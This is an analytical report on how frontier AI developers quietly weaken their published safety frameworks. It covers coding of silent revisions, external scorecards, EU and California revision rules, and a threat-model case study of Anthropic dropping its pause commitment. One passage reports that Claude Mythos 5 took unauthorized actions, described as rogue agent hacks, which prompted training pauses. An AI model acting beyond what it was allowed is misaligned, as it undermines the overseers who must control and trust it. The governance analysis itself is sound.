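Measuring erosion requires archived copies of every version, a list of the commitments in each, and a rule for deciding which changes are material. Someone other than the company should keep the archive. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) found nine cases where a developer had replaced a framework file without giving it a new version number. Most of the differences were trivial, such as a corrected surname, but Meta had narrowed the scope of its whole framework to exclude models that merely match the most capable ones. Anthropic has withdrawn three earlier versions of its Frontier Compliance Framework, a companion document, so readers can't check the company's published list of changes.

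The list of commitments matters because a deleted sentence leaves no trace in the new text. The analyst should also decide what counts as a material change before comparing versions. Otherwise readers can treat every edit as a weakened commitment or as tidying up, depending on what they already think of the framework.

### The silent revision rate

Zhu collected every public version of the safety frameworks of 12 developers, along with each developer's own account of what it had changed. The coding of a revision then has four steps:

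1. List every commitment, meaning any statement in which the developer commits itself to a practice, however weakly.
2. Find each commitment's counterpart in the next version and record whether the developer retained, strengthened, weakened, removed or relocated it. A relocated commitment survives only in a companion document or a non-binding section. Commitments with no counterpart in the earlier version count as additions.
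3. Decide whether the change is material. It is if it alters the commitment's scope, its threshold or trigger, who must act, how strong the obligation is, what the developer discloses, or what happens as a result.
4. Read only the developer's account of the revision and ask whether a reader would learn that this commitment had changed in this direction.

Under the rules, dropping an item from a list that begins with "including" is a material change, because the list defined what the commitment covered, but dropping one that follows "for example" is not. A commitment that becomes stronger in one respect and weaker in another counts as weakened.

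The last step sorts material changes into three groups:

| Status | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Announced | Meta's changelog states that its measure for high-risk models went from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations" |
| Partially announced | Microsoft had promised to discuss improvements to its framework every six months and changed this to at least every twelve; its changelog mentions only "adjusting the update cadence" |
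| Silent | OpenAI reduced a commitment to enable outside research and government access to a discretionary clause on outside evaluation, and none of the 12 items in its changelog mentions it |

"Silent" describes only the developer's account. The new text is public, so anyone with both versions and enough patience can find the change.

The silent revision rate has a strict and a lenient form:

strict rate = (P + S) ÷ M

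lenient rate = S ÷ M

- M is the number of material changes.
- P is the number that the developer partially announced.
- S is the number that it left silent.

Suppose a company makes 20 material changes, announces 6 of them, partially announces 7 and does not announce the other 7. The strict rate is (7 + 7) ÷ 20, or 70 percent, and the lenient rate is 7 ÷ 20, or 35 percent. The strict rate suits readers who need to know exactly what changed, while those who only want to know which part of the document to reread may prefer the lenient rate.

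### What developers leave out

Only seven of the 12 developers had published more than one labelled version. Zhu traced 710 commitments across 12 of their revisions. xAI made four of these revisions and published no account of any of them, so Zhu's rate of unannounced changes excludes them. The other eight revisions, by six companies, contained 392 material changes. The companies announced 140 of these, partially announced 134 and did not announce 118. The rate of unannounced changes is 64 percent if it includes partially announced changes (the strict rate) and 30 percent if it does not (the lenient rate).

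The rates depend on how finely the analyst divides the text. If one sentence in a changelog covers a whole section, an analyst who splits that section into ten commitments can count one partial announcement ten times. When Zhu counted sections instead, and treated a section as announced if the developer had announced any change in it, the strict rate fell to 49 percent and the lenient rate to 20 percent. The finer count is more useful to someone who relies on a particular commitment.

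Long explanations don't seem to help much with disclosing changes. Anthropic published more than 14,000 words about version 3.0 of its policy, mostly in narrative form, but it did not announce 27 of the revision's 86 material changes and only partially announced another 31. One of the unannounced changes removed a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards.

Zhu suggests that itemised lists do better, since the strict rate tends to be lower where the developer published more items (a correlation of −0.58). This evidence is thin, because it comes from eight revisions and the correlation almost vanishes, to −0.13, when the number of items is divided by the number of material changes. A redline, which marks every difference between two versions, is a safer remedy. Anthropic has published redlines for five revisions, though not for version 3.0. Zhu traced one of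 these redlines and found that it showed all five material changes, while the company's two written summaries did not fully identify two of those changes. But a redline marks trivial and important changes in the same way, so readers still have to judge which ones matter.

### Whether commitments are getting weaker

Of the 306 material changes to existing commitments traced across all 12 revisions, 230 (75 percent) weakened, removed or relocated a commitment. Including the 173 new commitments lowers the share to about 48 percent.

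The 75 percent figure is the better measure of erosion because it covers the promises people were already relying on. But it can't show that frameworks became weaker overall, because a new commitment may be worth more than the one a company dropped. Counting changes also gives each one the same weight. Meta's 2026 revision added 57 commitments, strengthened 13 and weakened 11, which counts as a clear improvement even though one of the 11 went from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". That change may well matter more than most of the additions.

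The size of the effect also varies between companies. Excluding Anthropic's revisions lowers the share from 75 to 67 percent. In Google DeepMind's latest revision, only 6 of 16 traced changes were weakenings.

Under the strict reading, companies left 70 percent of weakenings at least partly unannounced, compared with 52 percent of strengthenings. The share was higher for weakenings in seven of the eight revisions, though in one of those the difference was only two percentage points, and several of the seven had four or fewer strengthenings. Zhu reports a 2 percent probability of a difference this large arising by chance, but the test assumes that all changes are independent, and changes in the same revision aren't.

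The gap nearly disappears under the lenient reading, where 33 percent of weakenings and 30 percent of strengthenings were silent. Companies were about as likely to mention the general subject of a weakening as of a strengthening, but they were less likely to make clear that a change was a weakening. For example, when Google DeepMind removed the figure "2x" from a threshold for AI-accelerated research, it announced that it had "sharpened" its definitions.

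### How far to trust the coding

Anthropic's Claude, a language model, assisted with the first pass, and other runs of Claude did the reliability checks. Zhu reviewed the disputed cases, but no second person coded the changes independently. This is the study's main weakness, since models from one family may share misreadings, and Zhu also wrote the rules and held the hypothesis.

Using Anthropic's models to judge Anthropic's policy also looks like a conflict of interest, although the results were unfavourable to the company. The weakening share was 82 percent in one of its two traced revisions and 93 percent in the other, both above average.

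The coders agreed closely on whether a change was material and which way it went, but less on whether the developer had announced it. Two other Claude models also classified changes as announced, partially announced or silent. Their agreement with the final codes was 0.59 and 0.60, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Both scores are below 0.667, the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions. Most of the disagreement was over whether a change was announced or only partially announced.

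These judgements can change the results considerably. Before Zhu re-examined the disputed cases, the strict rate was 67 percent and the lenient rate was 53 percent. Afterwards, the strict rate had barely changed, but the lenient rate had fallen to 30 percent. It is therefore fairly safe to conclude that developers leave most material changes at least partly unexplained, but the exact number of changes they never mention is much less certain.

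### Two explanations for silence

Zhu compares two explanations. The first is structural secrecy, which Barkett and colleagues also saw in past disasters. Specialised staff know only their own part of a revision, and whoever writes the changelog describes the themes they had in mind and misses individual commitments that changed. If this explanation is right, the changelog should omit some changes, but it should be as likely to omit a strengthening as a weakening.

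The other is decoupling. In *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organisations often display a formal structure that their daily work doesn't follow. A company that wants its framework to look good would say more about what it has added than about what it has loosened, so weakenings should be harder to see than additions.

The large number of partial announcements fits structural secrecy, because a changelog written by theme would produce them. The gap between 70 and 52 percent fits decoupling. But that gap depends on the line between announced and partially announced, where the coders disagreed most, so the evidence for decoupling is weaker. Both explanations could be true of the same company. Zhu draws no conclusion about intent and notes that people who write changelogs may simply be proud of the new measures they worked on.

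Drafts and internal messages could help distinguish between the explanations. If a changelog's writers had a full list of weakenings and left it out, structural secrecy would be a poor explanation. Outsiders rarely see such records, but an embedded evaluator might.

### Scores, grades and pledges

Counting changes does little to show how good the framework was to begin with. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the same 12 developers against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54 percent, so an unrealistic benchmark doesn't fully explain the low scores.

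Stelling and colleagues scored whether a framework contained a commitment, not how good the commitment was. A company could score well for defining a threshold that was too high to catch a dangerous model. The scores also go out of date. Anthropic's score of 34 percent is for version 2.2 of its policy, which the company replaced in February 2026.

Two companies revised their frameworks during the study, so the versions could be compared. Google DeepMind had named three councils that reviewed its decisions, but its revision refers instead to an "appropriate governance function". It also began to allow comparisons with competitors' models to inform its deployment decisions. xAI had committed to outside testing of its safeguards, but kept only a statement that it "may" give outside testers fuller versions of its publications. Stelling and colleagues lowered the scores on the affected criteria,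 which gives a better idea of how much each change weakened a framework than a simple count does. However, changes outside the 65 criteria don't affect the score.

The Future of Life Institute assesses companies' conduct, including safety tests, whistleblowing and military work, as well as their text. Seven reviewers grade the companies on 37 indicators, and each decides how to weight them. This lets reviewers respond to things a fixed formula would leave out, but makes trends harder to read. The July edition had two new indicators and a new reviewer, so a company's grade could change even if its conduct and text stayed the same.

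Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* raises another objection. The institute has long campaigned for strong action on catastrophic risk, and several reviewers share its concerns, which is a good reason not to treat the grades as neutral. This matters less for trends, since a consistently severe panel would affect every edition, though these reviewers may react more strongly than others would to a broken pledge. Mistral, which came last, told Axios that the approach penalises companies that release their models' weights. That seems fair for indicators such as protection against users retraining a model, which a company can hardly provide once it has released the weights, but it doesn't explain why Mistral has not published a safety framework.

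A company can also keep a commitment's wording but stop following it, which only evidence about its conduct will reveal. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined 16 companies that had signed eight commitments in 2023 and 2024. It divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and checked each against what the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53 percent, with OpenAI highest at 83 percent and Apple lowest at 13 percent.

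A zero in this study means that the researchers didn't find enough public evidence, so the company may have kept its promise in private. This especially affects the worst result, an average of 17 percent on protecting model weights from theft, because companies have good reasons not to describe their security in detail. Wang and colleagues also point out that nobody set up a way to monitor the pledges. Without one, outsiders can't tell whether companies did anything they wouldn't have done anyway. A single round can't show whether disclosure is improving or declining, but repeating the study with the same indicators would.

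Some failures are easier to establish. Stelling and colleagues found that six developers had joined the Seoul commitments but had not published the framework they promised. They also note that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card (a document describing a model and its tests), although it had committed in its framework to sharing evaluation results.

### What the law requires when a framework changes

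Europe and California both regulate revisions. The EU's rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission could enforce them from August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Companies can show compliance by following the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) or by other means. California's SB 53 binds "large" frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, including affiliates, and sets the threshold for a frontier model at 10²⁶ computing operations, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025).

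| | EU code | SB 53 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Regular review | Every 12 months, or sooner if there are grounds to think the framework is inadequate or the company isn't following it | At least once a year |
| Account of a revision | A changelog that describes how and why the framework changed, with a version number and date | A justification for any material modification |
| Who receives it | The EU's AI Office, unredacted, within five business days of the company confirming the update | The public, within 30 days of the modification |

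*Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* sets out California's duty. The law does not define "material modification", so the developer is the first to judge whether it has to explain anything.

Neither regime clearly requires companies to list the commitments they changed. A company could justify a revision by saying that it had made its safeguards more flexible, without saying which ones. Zhu proposes that developers list every material change and its direction. This would take little work, since a company presumably knows what it has rewritten, and outsiders could check the list against the text. However, companies might label doubtful changes as neutral, or publish a redline full of trivial edits and leave readers to find the important ones.

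The existing duties don't appear to have made accounts more complete. The strict rate was 60 percent in the three revisions before SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and 67 percent in the five after it. With so few revisions, the difference could easily be due to chance.

Under the EU code, the AI Office, unlike the public, receives each version in full, so it could compare them without relying on the company's account. It could also ask for the company's own assessment, which must cover whether the framework is adequate and any times the company failed to follow it. A template that METR (2025) based on the code has separate headings for the events that trigger an assessment, its contents and the changelog.

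Stelling and colleagues note that SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a developer's own framework. A company that expects to break a commitment can avoid the fine by amending the commitment first. Without a good record of revisions, the fine may therefore encourage the erosion it was supposed to prevent.

### Indicators, triggers and false alarms

An outsider with two versions of a framework could start with these signs:

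| Indicator | Example | Possible innocent explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A weaker verb | Google DeepMind changed "will be updated" to "may be updated if deemed necessary" in a rule on its safety arguments | The company has put a firm duty elsewhere |
| A missing number | Google DeepMind dropped "2x" from its research threshold | The number had stopped tracking the danger |
| An unnamed decision-maker | Google DeepMind no longer names its three councils | The company has reorganised |
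| A longer interval | Microsoft went from six months to twelve | More frequent reviews were too rushed to be useful |
| A relocated commitment | Anthropic moved commitments on security audits to its compliance document | The new document is just as binding |

Not every problem will show up in the framework's text, so an analyst should also ask for figures on missed deadlines, waivers, the time outside evaluators get with each model, and the number of safety staff. Few companies publish these regularly, so a regulator or embedded evaluator may have to request them, ideally before anyone suspects a decline.

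Zhu found about 19 weakenings per revision on average, too many for each to trigger a full review. A reviewer who raised the alarm over every one would soon lose people's attention. It makes more sense to immediately review any weakening that affects what happens after a bad test result, who makes the decision, or the threshold itself. Material changes to the consequences of a test result, including additions and strengthenings, averaged only five per revision, which is few enough to read closely.

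Timing can justify a review too. Stelling and colleagues report that xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, and that Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded the ones for cyber capabilities. The version xAI published in August no longer had them. A threshold that disappears just after a model crosses it deserves an explanation, even though the earlier text was only a draft and the company may have had a good technical reason for the change. Some events should prompt a review even if the text hasn't changed. Examples in the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* include a serious incident or near miss, a major change in how the company develops models, and safeguards that have become less effective.

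Smaller weakenings should trigger a review when they accumulate. Suppose a company lengthens its testing interval from three months to four, then to five, then to six. Each change looks minor, but together they double the interval. An auditor who works only from the current text will treat every earlier weakening as normal. The analyst should therefore compare each new version with the original as well as with its predecessor, and review the whole group of commitments once several in it have weakened.

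Replaying past decisions is a practical way to tell which changes in wording weaken a rule. The analyst applies the old wording and then the new to the test results for the company's last few models. If the old rule would have delayed a model that the new one allows, the change has already weakened the constraint, and the company should have to explain why the delay would have been a mistake. If both versions lead to the same decision for every model so far, the change is less urgent. The analyst should then repeat the test with a hypothetical, somewhat more capable model, because the past models may not include the case the rule was written for.

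## A worked threat model of Anthropic's pause commitment

In February 2026, Anthropic gave up its commitment to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. Every version of the policy is public, so an analyst can build a threat model from the original text alone and then compare it with what happened.

Anthropic made the commitment in version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 19 September 2023. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous organisms, and set safeguards for each level. Anthropic placed its own models at ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of being able to copy itself and operate alone. If Anthropic could build such models before it could protect them, it would "pause the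 scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models".

Anthropic would test for the next level's capabilities every three months and after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure of training effort that also accounts for better techniques. It meant the tests to trigger early, to leave a margin of safety. If one triggered before the safeguards were ready, the company would stop training and analyse the risk. If the model was close to the next level, training would resume only once Anthropic had defined that level and put its containment measures in place. If the test had been too cautious, the company could write a new one, update the policy and resume training.

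### What an analyst could have foreseen in 2023

An analyst with only this document could have listed five threats:

- Anthropic could amend the policy unilaterally. As now, the board only had to consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust first.
- Anthropic assessed its own thresholds. It designed the tests, ran them and decided whether an alarm was false. It had not yet defined ASL-4, so it would also choose that level's threshold and safeguards later.
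- There was an escape clause. Anthropic could loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state scaling so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent. It would have to consult governments and make its case publicly as far as possible, but it would decide whether the emergency existed.
- The cost was likely to rise. Anthropic warned that higher levels might need research breakthroughs, and guessed that ASL-4 security would take several years of planning. It promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause, but did not say how long a pause.
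- Competitors were free to continue. Anthropic refused in a footnote to treat this as an excuse, writing that other companies' dangerous models did not make it acceptable for its own to be dangerous.

Cost and competition are reasons to abandon the commitment, while amendment, self-assessment and the escape clause are ways to do it. This difference affects the ranking, but a plain list hides it.

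### Ranking the threats with scores

The simplest way to rank threats is to multiply each one's likelihood by its severity. Failure mode and effects analysis, which American military engineers introduced in the 1940s, often adds a third factor for how hard the failure is to detect. The scores below run from 1 to 10. They are invented, and other people would choose different ones.

| Threat | Likelihood (L) | Severity (S) | Difficulty of detection (D) | L × S | L × S × D |
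| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unilateral amendment | 6 | 9 | 2 | 54 | 108 |
| Competitors free to continue | 9 | 5 | 2 | 45 | 90 |
| Self-assessed thresholds | 6 | 7 | 9 | 42 | 378 |
| Rising cost | 8 | 5 | 5 | 40 | 200 |
| Escape clause | 2 | 8 | 3 | 16 | 48 |

Adding difficulty of detection as a third factor moves amendment from first to third, because everyone can see a new version of the policy. Self-assessment moves from third to first, because outsiders can't easily tell whether a model is really below the threshold or the company has judged it leniently.

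Small changes in the scores can also change the ranking. Someone who trusted Anthropic's board more might give amendment a likelihood of 4 instead of 6, which would lower its two-factor score to 36 and move it from first place to fourth.

Detectability is a questionable factor for institutions because outsiders who spot an amendment may have no power to reverse it, whereas a factory that spots a cracked part can throw it away. The third factor could instead measure how hard it is for anyone to notice the failure and stop it. If amendment and self-assessment each score 9, cost and competition 8, and the escape clause 5, amendment again ranks first with 486, ahead of self-assessment with 378.

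Multiplying such scores is also mathematically dubious, since a likelihood score of 8 doesn't necessarily mean twice as likely as a 4. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox showed that similar scoring schemes can rank a smaller risk above a larger one. The scores are more useful for locating disagreements, because two analysts who rank amendment differently can find the number they disagree about and argue about that. The escape clause's last place is the only result here that holds under every reasonable change to the scores, so it deserves more confidence than the others.

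### Ranking with an attack tree

Schneier popularised another method in *Attack Trees* (1999). The analyst writes the failure at the top and breaks it down into the events that could cause it, noting whether one event is enough or several must happen together. For the pause commitment, again with invented probabilities, the tree could look like this:

- The commitment no longer delays a dangerous model (this needs both a reason and a way out)
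  - Anthropic has a strong reason to continue (either is enough)
    - The safeguards cost too much: 60 percent
    - A rival is close behind: 70 percent
  - Given a reason, Anthropic takes a way out (any one is enough)
    - The board amends the policy: 50 percent
    - The company judges that no model has crossed the threshold: 40 percent
    - The company uses the escape clause: 10 percent

If these events are independent, the chance of at least one reason is 1 − (0.4 × 0.3), or 88 percent. The chance of at least one way out is 1 − (0.5 × 0.6 × 0.9), or 73 percent. The chance that the commitment fails is therefore 0.88 × 0.73, or about 64 percent.

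The tree makes it easy to compare defences. Deleting the escape clause lowers the risk only to 62 percent. Making amendment hard enough to cut its probability from 50 to 10 percent lowers the risk to 45 percent. But a company that can't amend its policy may be more tempted to interpret it generously. If that raises the chance of a lenient judgement from 40 to 60 percent, the risk goes back up to 59 percent. Drafters would need to make both routes less likely. With amendment and lenient judgement at 10 percent each, the risk falls to 24 percent.

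### What happened to the commitment

Anthropic has published nine versions of the policy, according to its own log and its current policy page:

| Version | Effective date | Main relevance to the pause |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | Commitment to pause, with a narrow escape clause |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | Wider escape clause and less frequent testing |
| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | Separate thresholds for two levels of automated AI research |
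| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | Narrower security standard for ASL-3 |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | No pause commitment; Risk Reports and a Roadmap instead |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Statement that Anthropic remains free to pause |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | Power for the trust to request external reviews |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Revised threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Current version, still without the commitment |

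In version 2.0, the escape clause no longer required a rogue state or an imminent catastrophe. The new condition, as quoted by GovAI, was that another developer "will pass, or be on track to imminently pass" one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic could then lower its own safeguards on the grounds that doing so would add little to the danger, but it would have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act. A careless competitor is far more likely than a rogue state on the verge of causing a catastrophe. If the clause's likelihood score rises from 2 to 6, its two-factor score rises from 16 to 48, and it moves from last place to second. That change is a good reason to redo the ranking whenever the policy is revised.

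Version 2.2 excluded more kinds of insider from the attackers that ASL-3 security had to withstand. This narrowed the standard slightly in the same month that Anthropic first activated the ASL-3 safeguards. But Anthropic activated them as a precaution, without being sure that its model had crossed the threshold. An analyst worried about self-assessment would have expected it to wait until it was sure.

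Until February 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* opened by calling itself "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 calls it "our voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks". The company kept its ASL-3 protections and promised to make a serious effort to match a competitor's better safeguards if it could do so at similar cost. But it moved stronger security, designed to stop governments from stealing model weights, into its recommendations for the whole industry.

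The new version also requires a Risk Report every three to six months. The report must assess the overall danger from Anthropic's models, including some that it uses only internally, and explain why the company went ahead with them. If that decision depends partly on Anthropic adding little to the risk that competitors already pose, the board and the trust must approve the report. Version 3.0 also introduced the Frontier Safety Roadmap, and Anthropic has met some of the roadmap's non-binding goals. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that in October, almost three months early, the company finished an automated system for finding ways around its biological and chemical weapons safeguards.

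Anthropic has since paused some training voluntarily. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company stopped training unreleased models for several weeks in the summer after incidents that included unauthorised actions by Claude Mythos 5. *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Axios, 2026) adds that about 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy teams and had to meet set criteria before returning.

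Accounts of the November pause differ. Eadicicco describes a halt to the general release of new advanced models. *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the company postponed the start of its next model's main training from November to January and will wait 14 days before using a new model to help improve later ones. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" and reports that more than 100 staff are moving to safety work.

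These pauses show that Anthropic will give up some time for safety when no rule requires it to. Mowshowitz had promised to admit he was wrong if the company ever paused for an extended period at significant cost. Six weeks is arguably too short to count as extended, and the cost is unclear. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's shares rose on the news.

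### The survival calculation

A modest risk at each revision adds up quickly. If r is the chance that a revision removes a commitment, the chance that the commitment survives n revisions is:

(1 − r)ⁿ

If the risk of losing a commitment at each revision, r, is 15 percent, the chance that it survives four revisions is 0.85⁴, or 52 percent. Anthropic's pause commitment survived three revisions and disappeared in the fourth. Over the eight revisions to date, the chance of survival would be 27 percent. Drafters who want to be 90 percent sure that a commitment will survive four revisions need to keep the risk at each one below about 2.6 percent.

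The 15 percent is illustrative, and one removal in four revisions is too little evidence to estimate the true figure. The formula also assumes that all revisions are equally risky, but version 2.2 amended a footnote, while version 3.0 was a complete rewrite. Uncertainty about r also changes the answer. If r is equally likely to be 5 or 25 percent, its average is still 15 percent, but the chance of surviving four revisions is 57 percent.

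Even so, the calculation is a useful check on reassurances such as "the board probably won't remove this." That may be true of the next revision but not of the next four taken together, and Anthropic issued five versions in under five months in 2026.

### Why Anthropic dropped it

Anthropic gave three reasons in its announcement. The first was that the thresholds were ambiguous in practice. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high. A laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the end. The second reason was a political climate hostile to regulation. The third was that one company alone might be unable to achieve the safeguards for higher levels. The research organisation RAND had described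 the strictest security standard, meant to stop the most capable state attackers, as "currently not possible".

Together, these problems create a collective action problem. Anthropic argued that if it stopped while its rivals continued, less careful developers would take the lead and it would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Amodei still holds a version of this view. He calls a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", though he wants to slow development and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

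The collective action problem is real, but Anthropic already knew in 2023 that its rivals had made no such promise, and it rejected their behaviour as an excuse. It learned afterwards that governments had not stepped in to bind everyone. *What if Anthropic unilaterally paused capabilities*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that the collective action argument ignores many of the effects a pause would have. GovAI similarly thinks a pause would have been a credible signal of danger and might have prompted others to act. Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, expected that in the current political climate Anthropic would instead look alarmist, and that its rivals would find it easier to raise money and recruit staff. Nobody has tested either prediction, because the pauses since then have been short.

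Karnofsky's other main argument was that the old policy gave Anthropic's staff a reason to conclude that a model had not crossed a high threshold, because declaring that it had could have forced a pause that he thought might last years. This incentive would distort the company's understanding of the risk. The argument is a persuasive criticism of letting a company judge whether its own models have crossed a threshold, but it supports giving that judgement to someone else at least as well as it supports removing the required pause.

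### How others judged the change

GovAI reacted negatively at first but became more positive after a closer look. It had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and it thought an honest policy was better than a commitment the company wouldn't keep. It also valued the Risk Reports, especially their coverage of internal models. However, it thought dropping the commitment made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. It expected Anthropic to face less scrutiny for reporting such risks and justifying the release than for breaking a promise to pause. GovAI also worried that other companies would weaken their policies without adding comparable transparency.

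The escape clause had made the old commitments conditional in principle, as GovAI says, but the condition was quite specific. Mowshowitz points out that the clause in version 2 applied when another developer had passed a threshold or was about to, whereas Anthropic is now willing to pass one first. A company in the lead could not easily have used the old clause, so version 3.0 did more than make an existing exception obvious.

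The angriest critics were people who had relied on the commitment. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, said Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI risk at Cambridge, said Anthropic and its staff had used the commitment to dismiss critics, recruit people worried about safety and argue for voluntary rules when governments were more open to regulation. Anthropic had advertised the commitment. *Responsible Capability Scaling*, the company's statement for the British government, presents it as perhaps the policy's most notable aspect and stresses that Anthropic was adopting the policy "unilaterally".

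Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, accepted part of this criticism. He thought version 3.0 was an improvement, but he also thought it had been poor judgement to make the commitments sound far more ironclad than they were, as much of the original text and many employees' statements had done. Habryka agreed that the old policy was unworkable and that abandoning it was right, but he still wanted Anthropic held to account for breaking a promise. They disagree mainly about what Anthropic owed to those who had believed its commitments.

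### Erosion or correction

Four tests can help decide whether the change was erosion or a correction. The analyst should choose them before looking at the answers.

Both new safety information and competition prompted the change. The ambiguity of the biology tests was a real lesson about measurement, but the argument about falling behind is about competition.

The new policy only partly replaces the old rule. Risk Reports give people more information than they had before, and publishing one may embarrass the company into improving its safeguards. But no result in a report obliges Anthropic to delay a model.

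The old wording would probably not have led to a different decision for the models that existed in February 2026. Anthropic had the ASL-3 safeguards in place. On 10 February, it determined that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, was below the lower of the two thresholds for automated research, although it said that it was getting harder to rule out that a model had crossed it. Two weeks later, Anthropic removed that threshold and kept only a version of the higher one.

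In November, Anthropic told prospective investors that it had met its threshold for AI-assisted research, based on expected models and its overall rate of progress. According to Karnofsky, people generally understood the old policy to require protection against state-backed theft at about that level, and he saw no plausible way to get there in time without a pause or something close to one. Under the old wording, Anthropic would probably have had to respond to later models by pausing for a long time, interpreting the threshold very generously or finding a way to use the escape clause.

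Anthropic said openly that it was removing the pause commitment, but it left many smaller changes out of its account.

Anthropic was right that its thresholds needed correcting, but it removed the constraint instead of repairing it. However well-intentioned, the removal fits the definition of a direct attack rather than erosion, because it was a single public decision by people with the authority to make it. The erosion came earlier, when Anthropic widened the escape clause in 2024 while continuing to describe the policy as a public commitment. Chris Painter of METR warned that erosion could also follow the removal, since without fixed tripwires danger could rise slowly without ever setting off an alarm.

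### Defences that might have helped

| Defence | Threat it addresses | Main cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 90 days' public notice before any weakening | Amendment | Slower correction of mistakes |
| The trust's consent to any weakening | Amendment | Trustees could block a good change |
| An outside judge of the thresholds | Self-assessment | Deep access for outsiders, few of whom were qualified in 2023 |
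| A cash reserve for a pause of stated length | Rising cost | Less money for research and products |
| A fixed delay instead of an open-ended pause | Cost and competition | The safeguard may not be ready when the delay ends |
| A law that also binds rivals | Competition | Years of political effort, and possibly badly chosen thresholds |

Public notice alone would probably not have saved the commitment. Thomas says that staff could see early discussion of something like version 3.0 from January 2025, and drafts close to the final text for at least three months. Public notice would have given outsiders some of that time to respond, and they might have won extra commitments in return. GovAI suggests two that would have been fairly easy for Anthropic to adopt: minimum staffing or investment for the Roadmap's goals, and board approval before the company releases a model above a certain capability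 level.

An outside judge, such as the evaluators now working inside Anthropic, would have addressed Karnofsky's point about incentives. But if the board could still amend the policy, it might have responded to a ruling that a model had crossed the threshold by removing the commitment sooner. Requiring the trust's consent would have prevented this only if the trustees were willing to refuse, and nobody outside knows how they would have voted.

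A fixed delay looks the most promising. Anthropic could have promised to wait three months after crossing a threshold without the required safeguards, and to publish its reasons if it then went ahead. It could have estimated in advance how far the delay would set it back, and its conduct in 2026 suggests it will accept delays of several weeks. Three months is too short to build a safeguard that takes three years. But a short delay that a company observes would protect people better than an indefinite pause that it cancels before it is due. Only a law could have removed the competitive pressure, and GovAI argues that Anthropic's reasoning should have led it to push harder for one.

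### The problem of hindsight

Warnings in a document are easy to find once you know what happened. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff showed in *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975) that people who know an outcome rate it as more foreseeable. The five threats above come from the 2023 text, but someone reading it then might also have listed theft of the model weights, a takeover by an investor or a revolt by employees. A list of every possible threat would have included what happened, but it would not have been much help.

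There is some evidence that the outcome was foreseeable. Habryka set up a prediction market on whether the commitments would ever force Anthropic to pause, after Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, predicted a substantial chance that they would. Other critics had dismissed the policy as empty from the start. They were right about the pause, but they would also have expected Anthropic to avoid activating the ASL-3 safeguards, and Anthropic did activate them.

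An analyst can reduce the bias by giving version 1.0 to people who don't know the history and asking them to rank its weaknesses. Another option is to write the threat model for version 3.4 now and date it. It might include a Roadmap goal that Anthropic rewrites shortly before the deadline, a Risk Report with important evidence redacted, and a requirement for outside review that no model is ever capable enough to trigger. Each entry needs a probability and a date, so that readers can later check which threats the analyst missed and which never materialised.

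## Comparing the threat models of AI governance proposals

A company can promise to slow down, but it can't make its rivals do the same. Most proposals for stronger AI governance therefore give outsiders, such as a government agency, a licensed private regulator or a treaty body, the power to restrain a developer. This removes some of the threats to Anthropic's pause commitment but adds others, because outsiders also have their own interests and can lose their funding or legal authority.

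Five proposals show the range:

- Amodei's plan of November 2026 asks Congress to require risk assessments and outside testing at the leading AI companies. Evaluators would work inside the companies, and the government could block risky training. A developer would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.
- Dean Ball, a policy researcher, proposes voluntary certification in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. A government commission would license several private regulators. Developers that earn a certificate would gain protection from lawsuits over harm that customers cause by misusing their models.
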